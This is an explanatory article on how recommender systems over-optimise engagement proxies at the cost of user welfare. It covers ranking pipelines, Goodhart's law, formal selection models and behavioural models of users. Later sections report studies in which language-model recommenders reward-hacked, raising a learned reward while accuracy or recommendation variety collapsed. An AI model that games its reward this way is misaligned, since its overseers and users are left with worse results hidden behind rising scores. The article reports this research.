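# Over-optimisation of narrow proxies in recommender systems and its effect on user welfare

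## What do recommender systems optimise?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items (posts, videos, songs, products) for each user. Examples include Facebook's Feed, YouTube's homepage, the "For You" page on X (formerly Twitter), and the rows of suggestions on shopping and music services. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. Modern recommenders grew out of the "collaborative filtering" programs of the 1990s, which suggested to each user what people with similar tastes had liked.

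Most recommender systems work mainly from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Server logs record these but don't show whether a video was good for the person who watched it. Designers therefore optimise engagement as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for user welfare, which is the system's effect on how well the user's life goes. This can help users at first, since people tend to click on things they like. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where further gains stop helping the user or start to do harm. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

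### One request through the pipeline

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022), which has co-authors at Meta, Google and Spotify, describes the basic design that most large recommenders share. Before anyone opens the app, moderators and automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. The rest of the work happens in the second or so that a feed takes to load.

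The system starts by gathering candidates. The pool may hold billions of items, far too many to examine closely, so a cheap method cuts it to somewhere between a few hundred and a few thousand. Typically the system represents the user as a list of numbers (an "embedding") and each item as another, arranged so that similar lists indicate a likely match. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives the candidate set for a user u as

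$$C(u) = \{\, i \in I : \mathrm{sim}(f_u, f_i) \ge \tau \,\}$$

where I is the whole catalogue, f_u and f_i are the embeddings of the user and the item, and τ is a cut-off. Engineers set the cut-off loosely on purpose. A later stage can discard an irrelevant item that slipped through, but it cannot bring back a relevant one that never arrived.

Platforms draw their candidate posts from different sources. X (2026), in the documentation for its published code, describes using recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from the rest of the network whose embeddings match the user's past engagement. Facebook's feed in 2021 started with posts from friends, groups and pages the user had chosen. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, give the example of a hypothetical user with more than a thousand eligible posts. A lightweight model cut these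 to about 500 so that slower, more accurate models could process those that remained. *Facebook Feed AI system*, Meta's own description of the feed, also gives a figure of about 500.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each surviving candidate. X's model covers fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as four signs of displeasure: marking the post "not interested", reporting it, muting its author and blocking its author. Meta says Facebook's Feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Some predict indirect effects, such as how many further replies a post would attract if the user commented on it.

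The system then combines the predictions into a single score and sorts by it. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the batch. This keeps scores consistent and lets the company store them for reuse, but it means ten near-identical posts could take the top ten places. Most platforms therefore adjust the slate, the set of items the user sees together. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. In 2021, Facebook had rules to stop several videos from appearing in a row. Research systems often go further. *From Generation to Consumption* (2025) describes the mainstream method, in which a "generator" proposes several complete lists and an "evaluator" estimates the value of each list as a whole and picks the highest.

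### The weighted score

Prediction leaves the system with a dozen or more probabilities for each post, and it needs one number to sort by. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that user u takes action a on item i, and w_a is the weight the company gives that action.

An invented example shows how much rides on the weights. Post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from the user and a 1% chance of getting a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Keep the weight on likes at 1 and vary the weight on replies:

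| Weight on a reply | Score of post A | Score of post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | tie |
| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |

The user, the posts and the predictions are the same in every row. A different post ranks first because someone at the company changed a weight. What the system promotes depends on the weights, and better predictions don't help determine what those weights should be.

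Weights can also be negative. Suppose a block has a weight of −100, and post B has a 0.2% chance of leading the user to block its author, while post A has no chance of doing so. B's score in the bottom row then falls by 0.20 to 0.14, below A's. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights to demote posts that are likely to provoke them.

Picking a weight means judging what an action is worth, and to whom. Stray and colleagues define engagement as ordinary behaviour on a platform that people think correlates with value "to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", which leaves open whose value any given weight tracks. Replies look like a sign of interest, but Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user may reply because an item made them angry, click to find out what something is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation.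 An explicit like is better evidence than a click that the user valued the item, but it is hard to say how much better.

The weights Twitter published in March 2023 were lopsided. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one early reading of them, in which a like was worth half a repost, a reply was worth 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. In the example, weights of 0.5 for a like and 27 for a reply give post B a score of 0.83 and post A a score of 0.32.

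Those numbers are out of date, and the current ones are not public. X's 2026 documentation gives the formula and lists which actions count for or against a post, but it omits the weights. The trade publication PPC Land reports in *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that the weights were blanked out in the code X released in January 2026. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it looks, since a learned model now does what readable rules did in earlier versions. In the example, an outsider who knew the formula and every predicted probability still could not tell whether A or B would come first without the weights.

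The plain sum is also a simplification. Real scores include signals unrelated to engagement, such as a source's credibility, and the weights need not be constant. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said in September 2026 that the importance of each signal varies between people and even for one person over time. Minutes watched may be more informative about a viewer on a television, and likes may be more informative on a phone, where tapping is easy.

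### How the targets changed

Early recommender systems relied on users' ratings. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. Ratings are attractive because they are direct statements about an item, but most people rate very little of what they see. Clicks require no extra effort, and every visit produces them. Stray and colleagues describe behavioural data as many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or labels from paid raters.

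According to YouTube's own documents, its early recommendations ranked videos by overall popularity, but few people watched them. YouTube later ranked videos by clicks, and by 2012 it had become dissatisfied with that too. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) likened the practice to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly landed on it while channel surfing. Meyerson wrote in *YouTube Now* that ranking for views had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with cleavage in thumbnails, over videos that people actually watched.

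So YouTube switched to watch time, and its system favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the loss because it thought viewers were getting more value. Meyerson's post had also noted that longer viewing meant more revenue for video creators. Watch time suited the business and plausibly suited viewers too, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided the switch.

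Watch time also differed from what viewers valued. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To correct for this, YouTube brought back star ratings in a measure called "valued watchtime". It asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how other viewers would have responded, and YouTube checks the predictions against ratings it held back from training.

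In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that watching videos and reading news on the site was too often "just a passive experience" (Nieman Lab, 2018). He changed the product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to producing "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). According to the announcement excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed*, the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. In the weighted sum, that means larger weights on comments and shares. Facebook warned publishers that their video watch time might fall.

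Companies now describe their targets in terms of value and satisfaction, to varying degrees. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for its short-video service that goes beyond likes and watch time by learning from a "User True Interest Survey". Meta also says there that recommenders are "usually optimized using user activities", and lists watch time as the first example. YouTube tells video makers that its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. In his September 2026 interview, Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the aim is long-term user value, which YouTube gauges by whether people come back and feel that the platform delivered. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described the mechanism more plainly the same month. As Hutchinson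 (2026) summarises it in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips*, ranking rests on systematic predictions of how users will respond to a post. X's documentation describes a weighted sum of predicted actions and does not mention surveys.

These accounts come from the companies themselves. PPC Land notes that Beaupré's interviewer was also a YouTube employee and that the conversation included almost no data. A company can aim for long-term value and still use a score based mostly on clicks and time spent, and "people come back" is itself a measure of behaviour. Still, Meta's survey model and YouTube's star ratings are concrete additions to these systems, and both are meant to capture something that behaviour misses.

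### What counts as welfare

Whether a proxy tracks user welfare depends on what welfare is, and people who argue about feeds often mean different things by it. Three definitions are common, and each requires a different measurement.

On one view, users are better off the more they get what they want. Researchers can infer revealed preferences from what people do, such as what they click on and how long they watch. They can also collect stated preferences by asking people, through star ratings or questions such as Facebook's about whether a post was "worth your time". The two can differ, which is why Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, could use stated preferences to judge Twitter's engagement ranking.

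Another view emphasises considered preferences, which *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. These conditions seldom hold when people use their phones late at night, so researchers can't observe such preferences directly and instead approximate them by asking people to reflect. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people based on their own stated values. This task removes the temptation to keep scrolling, but it is also unlike using a real feed.

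The remaining view concerns users' health and mood, regardless of what they think of the feed. Psychologists measure life satisfaction by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent", and use other questionnaires for symptoms of depression or anxiety. Stray and colleagues found little consensus on how to define well-being, and in 2022 they listed measuring it on a live platform as an open problem.

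A user's choices, ratings, later judgement and mood can easily conflict. Someone who watches car-crash videos until one in the morning has revealed a preference for them and may give each one four stars, but the next day they may be tired and irritable and wish they had gone to bed. A report from a war zone can lower a reader's mood even though the reader is glad on reflection to have seen it.

Every measure can also mislead. Small changes in a survey's wording can shift the answers, and respondents tend to say what makes them look good. Behaviour can be misread too. If older people read more slowly, a system that treats time on a page as satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. The measures differ most in how much data platforms have. A platform records behaviour constantly, surveys a very small fraction of its users, and has no established way to track their well-being. Behaviour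 is therefore the easiest to optimise, even though it is the furthest from health and mood.

### Tests that select the system itself

Besides ranking items, platforms optimise by choosing which software changes to release. Before making a change, a platform usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns users to the current or altered version and compares the average results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the change. If the results are good, the platform extends the new version to everyone, often in stages.

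A ranking model picks the items that score highest, while A/B tests pick the versions of the system that do best on the company's chosen metrics. A new version might have a different model, different weights, larger thumbnails or an extra notification. Beaupré said that YouTube has hundreds of experiments running at any time, and that a redesign of its desktop homepage with larger thumbnails would not have gone ahead if it had reduced viewing. Because changes outside the ranking formula can also be judged by their effect on viewing, a company can remove watch time from its score entirely and still optimise for it through A/B tests.

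The choice of metric for the test therefore matters as much as the weights do. When YouTube switched from views to watch time in 2012, it lost a fifth of its views, a disastrous result by the old metric. But Meyerson reported that total viewing time rose at once, so the switch was a success by the new one.

Stray and colleagues describe numeric "guardrails" that companies use to cap how far a proposed change may lower other measures, such as the diversity or quality of content. Each guardrail applies to one change at a time, so small losses can add up. In a hypothetical case, each of twenty changes adds 0.5% to viewing time and lowers average satisfaction by 0.2%, a loss small enough to pass the guardrail or too small to detect. Together, the twenty changes raise viewing time by about 10% and lower satisfaction by about 4%. To measure the total effect, the company would have to compare its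 users with a group that had received none of the changes, and keep measuring satisfaction in both.

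## Why can a better proxy score mean a worse outcome?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control it. The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Neither version explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms, which often act together.

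### Four ways a proxy can fail

The simplest mechanism, which they call regressional, is luck. If a score is an item's real value plus some random error, the top-scoring items tend to be good and lucky, so they turn out worse than they looked. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of two ads that users click half the time. A model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 for each ad at random, so its predictions are right on average. But the system shows whichever ad has the higher prediction, which is 0.6 three times out of four, so the average prediction for the ad it shows is 0.55. When Fan and colleagues tested a real click-prediction model on public advertising data, predicted clicks on the top-scoring 2% of ads exceeded actual clicks by about 3.2%. Standard corrections still left an excess of roughly 2%, which they attribute largely to selection.

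This kind of error leads to disappointment, but the top-scoring item is still the best bet, which is one reason to doubt that the error belongs with the other kinds. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also objects that it doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about.

Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down outside it. Suppose a streaming service finds that people who watch for an hour enjoy their evening more than people who watch for ten minutes, and fits a straight line to the data. The line implies that six hours would be better still. That could be wrong because the true relationship was always a curve that only looked straight over the first hour, or because longer viewing has a new effect, such as cutting into sleep.

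In causal failure, the company raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who like an app open it often, so visits are a reasonable sign of enjoyment. If the company sends more notifications, visits go up but enjoyment may not. Autoplay can likewise increase watch time without increasing enjoyment. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who improves a class's test scores by altering them.

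Adversarial failure occurs when people exploit a measure for their own goals. When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, for example, video makers who wanted views learned to use misleading thumbnails. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for the special case in which the measure's owner pays people to raise it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A platform that pays creators by the view creates a similar incentive.

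### How hard can a system select?

These categories don't tell a designer how much optimisation is too much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out an answer for a simple model. Each item has a true value G, the goal, and a measured score M:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here ξ is the error. The "items" could be posts or whole versions of a ranking system that a company is choosing between. El-Mhamdi and Hoang first assume that the error is independent of the goal, so a bad item is as likely as a good one to be scored too high.

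Let ρ be the correlation between M and G across all items, where 1 means a perfect match. Let ε be the noise ratio, the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The two are related by

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$$

Now keep only the fraction α of items with the highest scores, and calculate the correlation again among those survivors:

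$$\rho_\alpha = \mathrm{Corr}(G, M \mid M \ge m_\alpha)$$

where m_α is the score that only a fraction α of items reach. As α shrinks, ρ_α can fall to about zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law: selecting harder raises the score and does nothing for the goal. In the strong form ρ_α becomes negative. The highest-scoring survivors are then worse on average than the other survivors, so selecting harder does harm.

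Which form appears depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the true goal value G is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only items with a proxy score above m survive, where m is well above 1. Every survivor then needs an error of at least m − G. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected excess over this minimum is the same for every value of G. Good and bad survivors therefore exceed the cut-off by the same average margin, and their scores give no further information about their quality.

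A power law, in which the probability density of an error of size x falls as x to the power −β, has a thicker tail. The larger an error already is, the larger its expected overshoot. Survivors whose true value is g have an average score of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

With β = 3.5 and a cut-off of 2, the best items (g = 1) that pass have an average proxy score of 2.67, while the worthless items (g = 0) that pass average 3.33. Worthless items seldom pass, but those that do have large random errors in their favour, so they tend to rank above the best items.

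Working the model through for ρ = 0.9 gives these average values of the goal:

| Items kept | Exponential error | Power-law error (β = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 2% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The exponential column levels off, which is the weak form. The power-law column peaks near the top 10% and then falls back towards 0.50, the average with no selection. It can't fall below that while the error is independent of the goal, because a better item always needs a smaller error in its favour to pass the cutoff. So in this version, even the strong form removes the gains from ranking without making the feed worse than a random one.

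El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selecting a smaller fraction than about ε is unwise when the error is thick-tailed. For ρ = 0.9, ε is 0.484, which they round up to 49%. For ρ = 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is accurate only to an order of magnitude, and it looks too strict. For ρ = 0.9, the turning point in the table is near 10%, not 49%, and the same calculation for ρ = 0.99 puts it near 3.5%. But a feed that shows 10 posts out of 500 candidates selects 2%, which is below both turning points.

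Thinner tails change the picture completely. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the survivors stays healthy until α falls to around

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

That is about 12% for ρ = 0.9 and about 2 in 100 billion for ρ = 0.99. Going past the limit also matters less, because the average value of the goal keeps rising even as the correlation weakens.

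The goal's tail also matters, and it may be thick, with a few posts worth vastly more to a user than the rest. If the goal has a thicker tail than the error, very high scores mostly come from very good items, and ρ_α approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. If the goal follows a power law but has a thinner tail than the error, harm still occurs, but only under very strict selection. In a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, with ε at 1/256, harm starts when selection is limited to about the top one in four million items.

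Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a similar division in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which studies how developers train language models on a learned score. They proved that when the score's error is independent of the goal, selecting ever more strictly for high scores brings the goal's average value back to its starting level if the error's tail is thick enough. If the tail is thin enough and the goal's value has no ceiling, the average rises without limit.

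### Errors that depend on the item

In practice a score's errors are unlikely to be independent of what it is scoring. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger by simulating a user whose answers drift towards whatever the system has already shown them. Each recommendation x is just a number, and the user has a lasting taste θ of 0.2. After t recommendations the user's current taste is

$$\theta_t = \frac{k\theta + x_1 + \dots + x_t}{k + t}$$

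where k is the strength of the lasting taste. With k = 5, past recommendations make up half of the current taste after five rounds. With k = 50 that takes fifty rounds. In each round the user asks for a larger or smaller number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 step-size settings and scored each by how closely 100 recommendations matched the user's current taste. The measure was calculated with k = 50, but the real user had k = 5, so it underestimated the force of habit. The measure and the goal still had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings. The setting that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal. The best setting for the goal scored 56,539 on it, so choosing by the measure lost more than 98% of the attainable score.

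The size of that loss depends heavily on the scoring formula. A perfect match scores 100,000 points in a single round, while a miss of 0.1 scores about 100, so a few near-perfect matches dominate the totals and a thick tail is almost inevitable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice. But it does show that a correlation of 0.8 across all the options guarantees very little about the option with the top score.

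Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and analyse two cases. In one, goal and error are jointly normal. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. If a is larger than b, the average goal among items scoring above a high cut-off m is roughly

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\; m$$

This grows without limit, although the correlation between score and goal among the survivors shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the coefficient is 0.8 when the covariance is zero, 0.71 when it is 0.25 and 1.0 when it is −0.25. The goal still improves under dependence, but at a different rate.

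Their other case has a thick-tailed error, and they construct it so that the worst items get the largest errors. The average goal above the cut-off then falls roughly as

$$\left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{s-1}$$

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger s means a thinner tail. This goes to zero, the lowest value the goal can take. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the word "strong" for this outcome, a stricter use than in the 2024 paper, where a decline from the peak was enough.

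The decline is faster when the tail is thinner. At a cut-off of ten times η, the average goal is about 1/100 for s = 3 and 1/1,000 for s = 4. When huge errors are rarer, only the worst items get them, so a huge score is stronger evidence that an item is very bad.

This example is constructed, but it shows that for engagement ranking to be worse than no ranking, the items whose engagement most exaggerates their value would have to be the most harmful ones. A scam that attracts many clicks is one such item.

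### When gains come at the expense of something else

A proxy can also do harm by leaving something out, even if it measures everything it covers perfectly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a recommender whose designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The model represents the limits on users' attention and screen space by capping the sum of the attributes' squares at 100.

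Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designer optimises a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality only. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the feed starts out like a chronological one, strong on diversity and well-being. Optimisation then takes it along this path:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
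| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, but true utility rises to 20, falls back to its starting value and then drops below it. The last step is an especially bad trade, raising the proxy by about 1% while cutting true utility by about 12%. Someone who saw only the first two rows would have concluded, correctly at that point, that the proxy was working.

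Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why utility rises and then falls using sensitivity, which is roughly the extra utility from putting a little more of the shared resource into one attribute. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises utility. When all four attributes are at 5, each sensitivity is 0.1. Beyond that point, moving more resources from diversity to revenue lowers utility, but nothing in the proxy stops it.

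Their Theorem 1 states that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it further to gain revenue, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which having the omitted attributes at their minimum is disastrous. First, increasing any attribute far enough must eventually lead to an impossible or undesirable state, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then ends with utility below whatever level the designer would regard as unacceptable. This holds for every optimisation method and every choice of proxy attributes that omits something. The worked example shows why the second condition is needed. Omitted attributes there cannot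 fall below zero, so utility never falls below 14.1, and a feed that started at 12 would have ended with higher utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer ways out. One is to forbid the system from changing the attributes it doesn't measure, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example this prevents the loss but also prevents any improvement, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and engagement quality already use up all the room that is left. (Minimum thresholds, the subject of a later section, are a looser form of this idea.)

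The other solution is to revise the proxy at intervals. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest current sensitivities, small gains in the proxy are also gains in utility. The designer lets the system run for a while, recalculates the sensitivities and chooses the attributes again. In the example, the designer optimises revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, then stops. Combining the two methods also works. At each step, the designer optimises only the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest. Trading diversity for revenue takes that pair from (7, 1) to (5, 5), and trading well-being for engagement quality does the same.

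The guarantee for revising the proxy holds only if the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. Without the no-waste condition, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

The designer must also know the sensitivities, and for recommenders this is the hardest requirement. YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to "valued watchtime" look like revisions of this kind. But to know when to stop trading away well-being, a designer needs to know how much of it is left, and if that were easy to measure, the proxy could have included it from the start. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents that write new reward functions for a live recommender, which could make revisions much more frequent. It also acknowledges that recommenders have no "clear oracle for user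 satisfaction" and that evidence about the true objective takes days or weeks to arrive, so the agents have to judge a new proxy largely by other proxies.

### Do real recommenders meet these conditions?

The four-attribute model depends on the attributes competing. Some competition is unavoidable, since a screen has a fixed number of places and a day has a fixed number of minutes. But improving one attribute requires worsening another only when the system is already using all its resources. At (3, 3, 3, 3), the squares add up to 36 out of a possible 100, so all four attributes could improve together.

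Some evidence suggests that real systems have slack of this kind. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a campaign that temporarily changed what a platform showed users, with the aim of improving their welfare. Users' responses to the unfamiliar content gave the system data that its usual recommendations had kept it from collecting. The resulting update matched content to users better, and engagement rose. So a change made for users' benefit need not reduce engagement. However, the study measured behaviour and not welfare, and a campaign that ends up raising engagement may not have done what its designers wanted.

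It is harder to say whether errors have thick tails, because we would need to know each item's true value to each user. The available evidence is indirect, since it describes scores rather than the gap between a score and someone's welfare. Fan and colleagues found that their model's raw scores for ads were very close to a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score the output of language models and found mostly thin tails, with one ambiguous result.

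The usual ranking formula, a weighted sum of probabilities, offers some protection because the score can never exceed the sum of its positive weights. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. But a bounded score can still behave like a thick-tailed one over the range that matters, particularly if a rare action has a weight many times larger than the others. Bounding the score also doesn't limit the harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that if a few outcomes are disastrous but have ordinary scores, the error for those outcomes is enormous, and its thick tail comes from the goal. The assumption that the error is independent of the goal also looks doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice for the systems they studied, and it would be surprising if engagement were different.

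Experiments on recommenders built from language models show that optimisation can be strong enough for this to matter. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, trained a small model on Amazon's industrial and scientific products, using several rewards. One reward was the similarity in meaning between the recommended product and the one the customer chose next. Another was the score that an older recommender gave the product. Both rewards kept rising during training after accuracy had begun to fall. At the end of training, the customer's actual next product was in the top ten 5.9% of the time with the similarity reward and 8.9% with the older recommender's score. With a simple reward for naming exactly the right product, the figure was 17.1%.

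The damage can be harder to spot than that. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, also trained a language model on an older recommender's scores, this time on beauty and sports products. In one of their four set-ups, the share of users whose next product was in the system's top ten barely moved, from 8.51% to 8.43%, but the number of different products that the system ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. Across the four set-ups, that number fell by between 36% and 80%.

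The older recommender produced 3,407 different first choices when Li and colleagues used it directly to rank the beauty products, so it did not cause this problem by itself. They traced part of the problem by splitting each score into the product's average across all users and a remainder specific to the user. Training on the average alone left 32 different first choices for 15,750 users. Training on the remainder gave 1,830, with a small loss of accuracy (8.13%) in that set-up. The model had learned to recommend products with high scores for everyone because this easily increased its reward. A company that monitored only accuracy could have missed the drop in variety.

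Both experiments used small models and old shopping data, and measured success by how well the models predicted the next product, which is itself a record of behaviour. They show that training can continue past the point where it improves a ranker, but not that platforms let this happen with live feeds, where engineers can see the results and stop.

Evidence from live systems shows a milder effect. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender whose designers considered their learned reward model "susceptible to reward hacking", meaning that training could raise the reward without improving the recommendations. They ran an A/B test comparing training on this model with training on users' actual responses. Watch time rose by 0.54% with the reward model and by 0.61% with the responses, so the reward model still achieved most of the gain. But the responses are also based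 on how long people watch, so using them helps to close the gap between predicted and actual behaviour without narrowing the gap between behaviour and welfare.

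## What does engagement reveal about what people want?

Even a perfect prediction of what someone will do does not explain why they do it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a user who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. The platform logs the same twelve seconds whether the user enjoys such videos and wants more, found this one eye-catching but thinks the whole genre is a waste of time, hated it, or stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking.

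The economist Amartya Sen raised this problem in the 1970s. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown connects the problem to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. A click is evidence that a user wants something, but little evidence of whether they want to want it.

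More accurate models may not help. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent across people, so a system trained for accuracy will learn mostly about reactions. This is an argument from cognitive science, not an experimental result, but it fits what people do when they plan ahead. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, tracked customers of an online DVD rental service for four months. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, for longer than films they wanted to watch, such as action films. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of their rental order if the first was one they felt they should watch.

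### Two decision-makers in one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They assume a platform that wants only to make its users happy, and compare it to a party host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad, but the guests may have been hoping that the host would take the crisps away.

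In the model, an impulsive System 1 and a deliberate System 2 share one user, who goes through a stream of items. System 1 reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its gains and losses as the user's utility. Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, the content's "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to System 1. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
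- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that System 2 still has an interest in seeing more.
- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that System 2 would like to leave, but it gets the chance only when an item fails to hook System 1. This adds p/(1−p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. The user's expected utility from a visit is therefore

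$$g_S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

and expected engagement, measured as the number of items consumed, is

$$g_T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The moreishness term counts against the user in the first formula and in the platform's favour in the second. Three invented feeds, with W = 1, show what that does:

| Feed | p | q | v | Items wanted | Unwanted extra items | Utility | Engagement |
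|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.25 |

The feeds' order by engagement is the exact reverse of their order by utility. Feed B has the same value and span as A, but it is harder to put down. Feed C is no harder to put down than A, but it holds people because it takes longer to give them what they came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

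Kleinberg and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that if the feed with the most engagement is not the one that is best for the user, then either it is more moreish than the best feed, as B is, or it has a longer span and a lower value, as C does. Much of the public argument about feeds concerns the first problem. The second involves no loss of self-control, and a user might never notice it.

A companion result shows that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every v is within 0.1 of 3, and the best available feed holds people for two items. Choosing by engagement then lowers the user's utility by at most about 0.56, from about 4.

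### Why people stay with a feed that serves them badly

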